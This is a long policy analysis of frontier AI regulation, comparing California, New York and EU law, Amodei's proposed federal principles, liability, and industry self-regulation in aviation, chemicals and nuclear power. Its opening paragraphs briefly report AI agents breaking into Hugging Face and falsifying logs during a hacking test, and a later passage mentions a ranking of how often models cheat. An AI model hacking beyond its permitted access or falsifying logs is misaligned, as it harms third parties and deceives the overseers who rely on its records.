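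OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. One could argue that it meets the definition that covers deception, because the agents falsified logs during a test meant to measure hacking. The Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear whether the attack triggered California's law, New York's law or a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

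An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several amendments that weakened the bill, including one that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Regulators therefore lose the chance to learn from near misses, which can reveal a danger before it causes harm.

A broader definition would not have been enough, because the 15 days to report an incident start only when the company discovers it. OpenAI took months to discover some of what its agents had done. A company that monitors its models less has less to report, and doing so breaches SB 53 only if the company's own framework promised more monitoring.

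According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has proposed closing this gap by amending the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI already pays for much of this monitoring, so the amendment would impose a similar cost on its rivals.

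In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower law a mistake.

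### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 meets part of what AI company employees asked for in their 2024 open letter. Large developers must give some staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

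These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrow coverage. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The protections for safety staff apply only to reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not to the press.

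The maximum penalty for a large developer that breaches SB 53 is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its summer 2026 rate. The legislature had cut that maximum from $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the group had misread it, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, so vague wording may protect a company better than a clear promise.

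California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, whose remedies SB 53 leaves in place. The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to investigate an AI company after an incident. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

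### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Legislators had set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the changes cut both by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

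New York's law kept two advantages over California's. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers, can write rules under the act. As the technology changes, the office could tighten requirements without waiting for the legislature.

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Companies that sign the code commit to setting a limit on acceptable risk and to proceeding only if a model stays within it. OpenAI, Anthropic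 and Google signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but must still comply with the act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
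| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Express power to stop a model | None | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

At OpenAI's summer revenue rate, a 3% fine would be about $1.2 billion, enough to affect a decision about a launch. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market also matters, but the Commission must first try to resolve the problem with the company. Even after a withdrawal, the company could keep training the model and sell it everywhere else. The act also does not cover models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market, so it might not have covered the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

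Unlike a company's promises, all three laws also bind its rivals. But none of them directly limits the speed of development, and in Gan's model, requiring safety work was not enough on its own to stop the race.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would go further. It is an outline in an essay, not a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

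1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
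3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give independent evaluators access roughly like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams.

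The power to block training and internal use would be the biggest change from current law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called for mandatory testing and a power to block models in June. A government that could act only at release would have had no power over OpenAI's prototype. Internal models also speed up the race because they help to build their successors. But an agency cannot block a training run that it doesn't know about, so the second principle depends on the first and third for information.

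According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it considerably. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase a company could exploit. If the law counted a 10% improvement as significant, a company could improve its model by 9% three times, gaining almost 30%, without ever waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait instead of with its immediate predecessor.

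Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed wait is too short and that Amodei's proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically. The wait of 60 to 90 days limits how often a new model can contribute to the next one, but not how large each improvement can be. The pacing principle is meant to limit the size of improvements, but it is the least developed of the five principles. Amodei would still have to choose a measure for it, and the proposals based on computing power, perplexity and capability tests all have loopholes.

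### A ban, and the votes for either

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the gas is not enough.

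The pause would apply to all American companies and change their incentives around regulation. At present, a company that dislikes a proposed law benefits if Congress does nothing. During a pause, it would have to wait until Congress or an agency acted, so it would have a strong reason to want regulations soon, though it might also press for weak ones.

The permanent ban would be harder to apply, because AI is already better than people at many intellectual tasks and worse at others. Regulators would have to decide which abilities count and how to measure them before a company finishes the model. The China objection is stronger against a pause than against Amodei's plan, because nobody knows how long Congress would take.

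Neither proposal is close to becoming law. A bill on safety reviews for AI models stopped in the Senate on September 29, the day Trump signed the White House Accord. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which begins in January 2027. A spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said AI would be a top priority.

Trump could still veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so an override would need many Republican votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction.

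### Would the law favour the companies that wrote it?

Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic less than its rivals, because it already follows some of them voluntarily and because a large company can absorb the cost of risk assessments more easily than a newcomer. This partly supports David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 addresses part of the concern by exempting small companies from the most expensive duties. Anthropic's remaining advantage is less of a problem than it seems, because any rule that brings rivals up to the practice of the most careful company will cost that company least.

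Anthropic's lobbying gives better grounds for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Under that standard, an agency could not act on worrying but inconclusive test results, and Anthropic says its own tests are often inconclusive. Bullock concludes that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

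Amodei has promised that one of his top priorities will be passing as much of the five principles as possible. Anthropic can show it means this by supporting a strong bill once somebody introduces one. If it opposes every actual bill, the essay will look more like public relations.

### Can regulators judge a model?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Mowshowitz similarly worries that xAI or Meta could game a required risk report fairly easily.

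The effect of an unclear test result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, the launch goes ahead, but if the company must show that the model is safe, the launch waits. Amodei's wording lets the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which seems to put the burden on the government. Putting it on the company would better fit how little anyone knows, although the company might then wait indefinitely for proof that nobody can supply.

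This objection applies less to the waiting period. An inspector would have to check whether a company used a new model for capability research during the wait, largely from computer logs, but would not have to predict what the model might do. Laws could therefore limit speed even before anyone can measure danger well, which is a good reason to treat the speed limits as more than an addition to the tests.

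Companies could also look for lenient evaluators. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed in June that a rating and assignment system should match evaluators to companies to prevent this. The White House Accord lets companies choose their own evaluators.

### Rivals abroad and state laws at home

A long waiting period could use up much of the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each of three successive generations of models lost the full 60 to 90 days, the total delay would be six to nine months. This is an upper estimate, because work with older models could continue and Chinese companies would probably slow down too. Besides export controls, Amodei wants to block China's remote access to data centres and improve protection against theft and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The argument depends on those measures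 working. If they fail badly, the wait would sharply reduce the American lead, and the agency would need the power to shorten it as well as to extend it.

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it.

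Companies complain that 50 different state laws would be costly to follow, and a single standard would make sense for many ordinary uses of AI. Mowshowitz accepts one for matters such as content labelling, but not for frontier models. In the new essay, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That freedom matters for the race because states have moved faster than Congress. If a federal law had barred stricter state rules in 2025, California could not have considered new monitoring rules within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

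### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability can reduce the incentive to race without anyone having to decide how fast AI development should go. The California attorney general, announcing the suit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), argued that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's unsafe experiments. Liability would move that cost, part of the hazard externality, back to the company.

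In the example of two companies competing for a prize of 100, going fast gains a company 31 but adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that does the public 1,000 of harm. Damages of 310, less than a third of that harm, would cancel the gain, because 10% of 310 is 31.

But victims may lose in court because they cannot prove which model helped an attacker or that the developer was careless. If the company had a one in four chance of paying, damages would have to reach 1,240 to deter it, more than the harm itself. A catastrophe could also leave the company unable to pay. Liability is therefore most useful against harms large enough to hurt a company but small enough for it to cover.

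The kind of liability also affects whether companies have a reason to slow down. Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, roughly as in most American accident law, even if they have complied with an AI law. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that this kind of rule encourages people to be careful but not to do less of a risky activity, because those who take reasonable care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. An AI company that ran every standard test could race at full speed and owe nothing for any harm that followed. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm however careful it had been, so it would have a reason to slow down too. Companies would object that this makes them pay for their customers' crimes.

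Compulsory insurance could make AI companies pay for risk before any harm occurs. If a company had to insure a model before training it, a cautious insurer would charge more for a rushed schedule, and the company would pay the higher premium even if nothing went wrong. Insurers would have as much trouble estimating the risk as regulators do, but they would lose their own money if they got it wrong. They would also cap what they cover, so the worst catastrophes would remain largely uninsured.

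## What happened when other industries policed themselves

Other industries used resident inspectors, safety codes written jointly by competitors, and insurance that charges careless companies more long before frontier AI existed. Boeing's own employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. American chemical companies adopted a joint code in 1989, but those that signed it then cut their pollution no faster than those that did not. Nuclear utilities began inspecting one another's plants after an accident in 1979, and most people who have studied the arrangement think it worked.

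### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet, in December 2010. Boeing responded the next year by putting new engines on the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. The engines were larger and sat differently on the aircraft, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

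The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents and managers.

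The pressure to compete with the A320neo affected Boeing's schedule and budget. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing and considered cutting thousands more elsewhere. A year later, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup speed indicator because of its cost and because it might have required pilots to train in a simulator.

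Avoiding simulator training was a selling point because it let airlines move their 737 pilots to the new model cheaply. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed the training. In June 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request.

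These records tie commercial motives to safety decisions more closely than anything published about OpenAI's failures in July 2026. Most of them concern cost and training without naming Airbus, but cheap training was one of Boeing's selling points against Airbus.

The FAA also relied on Boeing to check its own work, authorising some Boeing employees to judge on the agency's behalf whether designs met federal requirements. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

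The committee documented four cases in which these representatives failed to serve the FAA's interests. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

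The 737 MAX was only partly the failure of self-regulation that Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes, because the FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft. The FAA lacked information, and its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The threat of losses did not protect passengers either. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion when governments grounded the aircraft for well over a year, but that was after the crashes, and presumably nobody at Boeing had expected the loss. The article warns that competitive tension is even greater in AI.

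### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach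 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of the program, and these large firms owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate.

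Firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that did not. After 1990 the members also improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. In a second analysis of changes within each firm, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm.

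King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. Non-members' annual rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study. Anyone looking only at members' emissions might have credited Responsible Care with a fall that was steeper among non-members.

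The study's models explained only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used different methods and found a worse effect, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

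*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why self-regulation schemes struggle. One reason is adverse selection, where poor performers join to hide behind the group's good reputation. Another is moral hazard, where members take credit for belonging but avoid the work. Both problems can occur only if outsiders cannot tell members apart.

The evidence on accidents is more hopeful. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Another method gave an estimate about a fifth as large. The same code may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. This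 suggests that voluntary schemes work better on harms that companies already have reason to avoid.

Critics of Responsible Care often called for outside inspectors. In 2002 the programme's managers responded to King and Lenox's research by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. This does not contradict the earlier result,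 because the study measured what certification added to membership, not the effect of membership itself.

These studies cannot rule out a small benefit, but they give reason to doubt that auditors alone will make the White House Accord work. Responsible Care's auditors mainly certify that a company has a suitable management system, so a company can pass without reducing the harm, as it can under the accord.

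The Responsible Care programme continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. The report gives no figures for non-members, so it cannot show whether the programme caused the fall.

### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

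In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's investigative panel recommended a new industry body, and utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). James Ellis, who later ran the institute, credits a shared crisis, the strong leadership of William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

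INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. According to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, the inspections are intrusive, and utilities help develop the standards but INPO decides. The inspectors look for excellence, not just compliance with federal rules. Engineers who inspect other companies' plants also bring home ideas for their own.

INPO then rates each plant. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, chief executives see a ranking of the companies from best to worst in a closed session once a year. The chief executive of a company at the bottom has to face colleagues who know that an accident at one of its plants could ruin them all.

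Poor ratings also cost utilities money. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) notes that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, they pay for one another's accidents and have a direct reason to want honest ratings.

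The strongest sanction comes from the government, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for describing the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can also criticise a plant owner's management directly to its directors. INPO's president did this after the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had slept on duty, and the owner's two top executives left within months.

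The case that INPO worked is based on a long improvement in reactor safety. Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor around 1980 to well under one, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit INPO's comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives for the improvement. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a similar body, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

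It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities had a financial reason to improve reliability, because a plant in an emergency shutdown sells no electricity.

The nuclear industry's record also includes a serious failure. In late 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Workers then found a hole the size of a football in the steel of the reactor vessel. INPO's inspections had not prevented this either. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* argues that the NRC gave in to the industry more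 generally. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages staff to be candid with inspectors but makes it hard for outsiders to judge a plant's safety and leaves the public dependent on the NRC.

### What AI companies have and lack

INPO had four things that the other two schemes lacked in whole or in part:

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI companies, December 2026 |
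|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's accident hurt the others? | No, airlines could buy from Airbus | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation, regulation and insurance | Somewhat |
| Do inspectors have real access? | Yes, but they worked for Boeing | Not until the 2000s | Yes | At Anthropic; OpenAI has promised it |
| Does a bad result cost anything? | Not before the crashes | Very little | Yes | Only reputation |
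| Can a regulator stop the work? | Yes, but it was poorly informed | Yes, under pollution laws, but with no link to the code | Yes, and INPO could inform it | Not in the United States |

AI companies come closest on giving outsiders access. METR's staff at Anthropic do not work for the company and can publish what they find, so they are more independent than Boeing's representatives. INPO's practice of using staff from other utilities as inspectors would be much harder to copy. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so their engineers could share better procedures with other plants without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars.

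AI companies face weaker sanctions than nuclear operators do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how their planned standards authority would punish a member, and no shared insurer charges them for one another's risks. Gray Swan's public ranking of how often models cheat resembles INPO's ranking of nuclear plants, but a chief executive whose model does badly does not face peers who would pay for its accidents. No American agency can stop a model the way the NRC can shut down a plant. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential oil spill commission concluded that the offshore industry, even after seeing what an accident could cost, would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight.

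Whether AI companies share the damage from an accident may matter most, because it determines whether they want one another inspected. Suppose inspections would cut the chance of a serious accident at company B from 10% to 5%. If an accident there would lead the government to halt every company's work, and the halt would cost company A 20, the inspections are worth 1 to A. But if the government punished only B, and A picked up customers worth 10, the inspections would leave A worse off by 0.5 even if they were free.

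The attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for new rules that would cover every company, but California sued only OpenAI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public three days later. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences to any utility for nearly a year. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities supported INPO because they recognised that any one of them could affect all the others.

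AI has not yet caused harm on the scale of Bhopal, but companies may not need a disaster that large before they cooperate. Bhopal killed thousands and led to a code without sanctions, while Three Mile Island caused no known immediate deaths and led to INPO. The difference depended more on how badly the next accident would hurt the other companies than on the number of deaths. A government could give AI companies a similar stake in each other's safety by pausing training across the industry after a serious incident at any one of them. Careful companies would object to being punished for a rival's mistake, and a company that had an accident would have even more reason to hide it, so the rule would need inspectors who could find out anyway.
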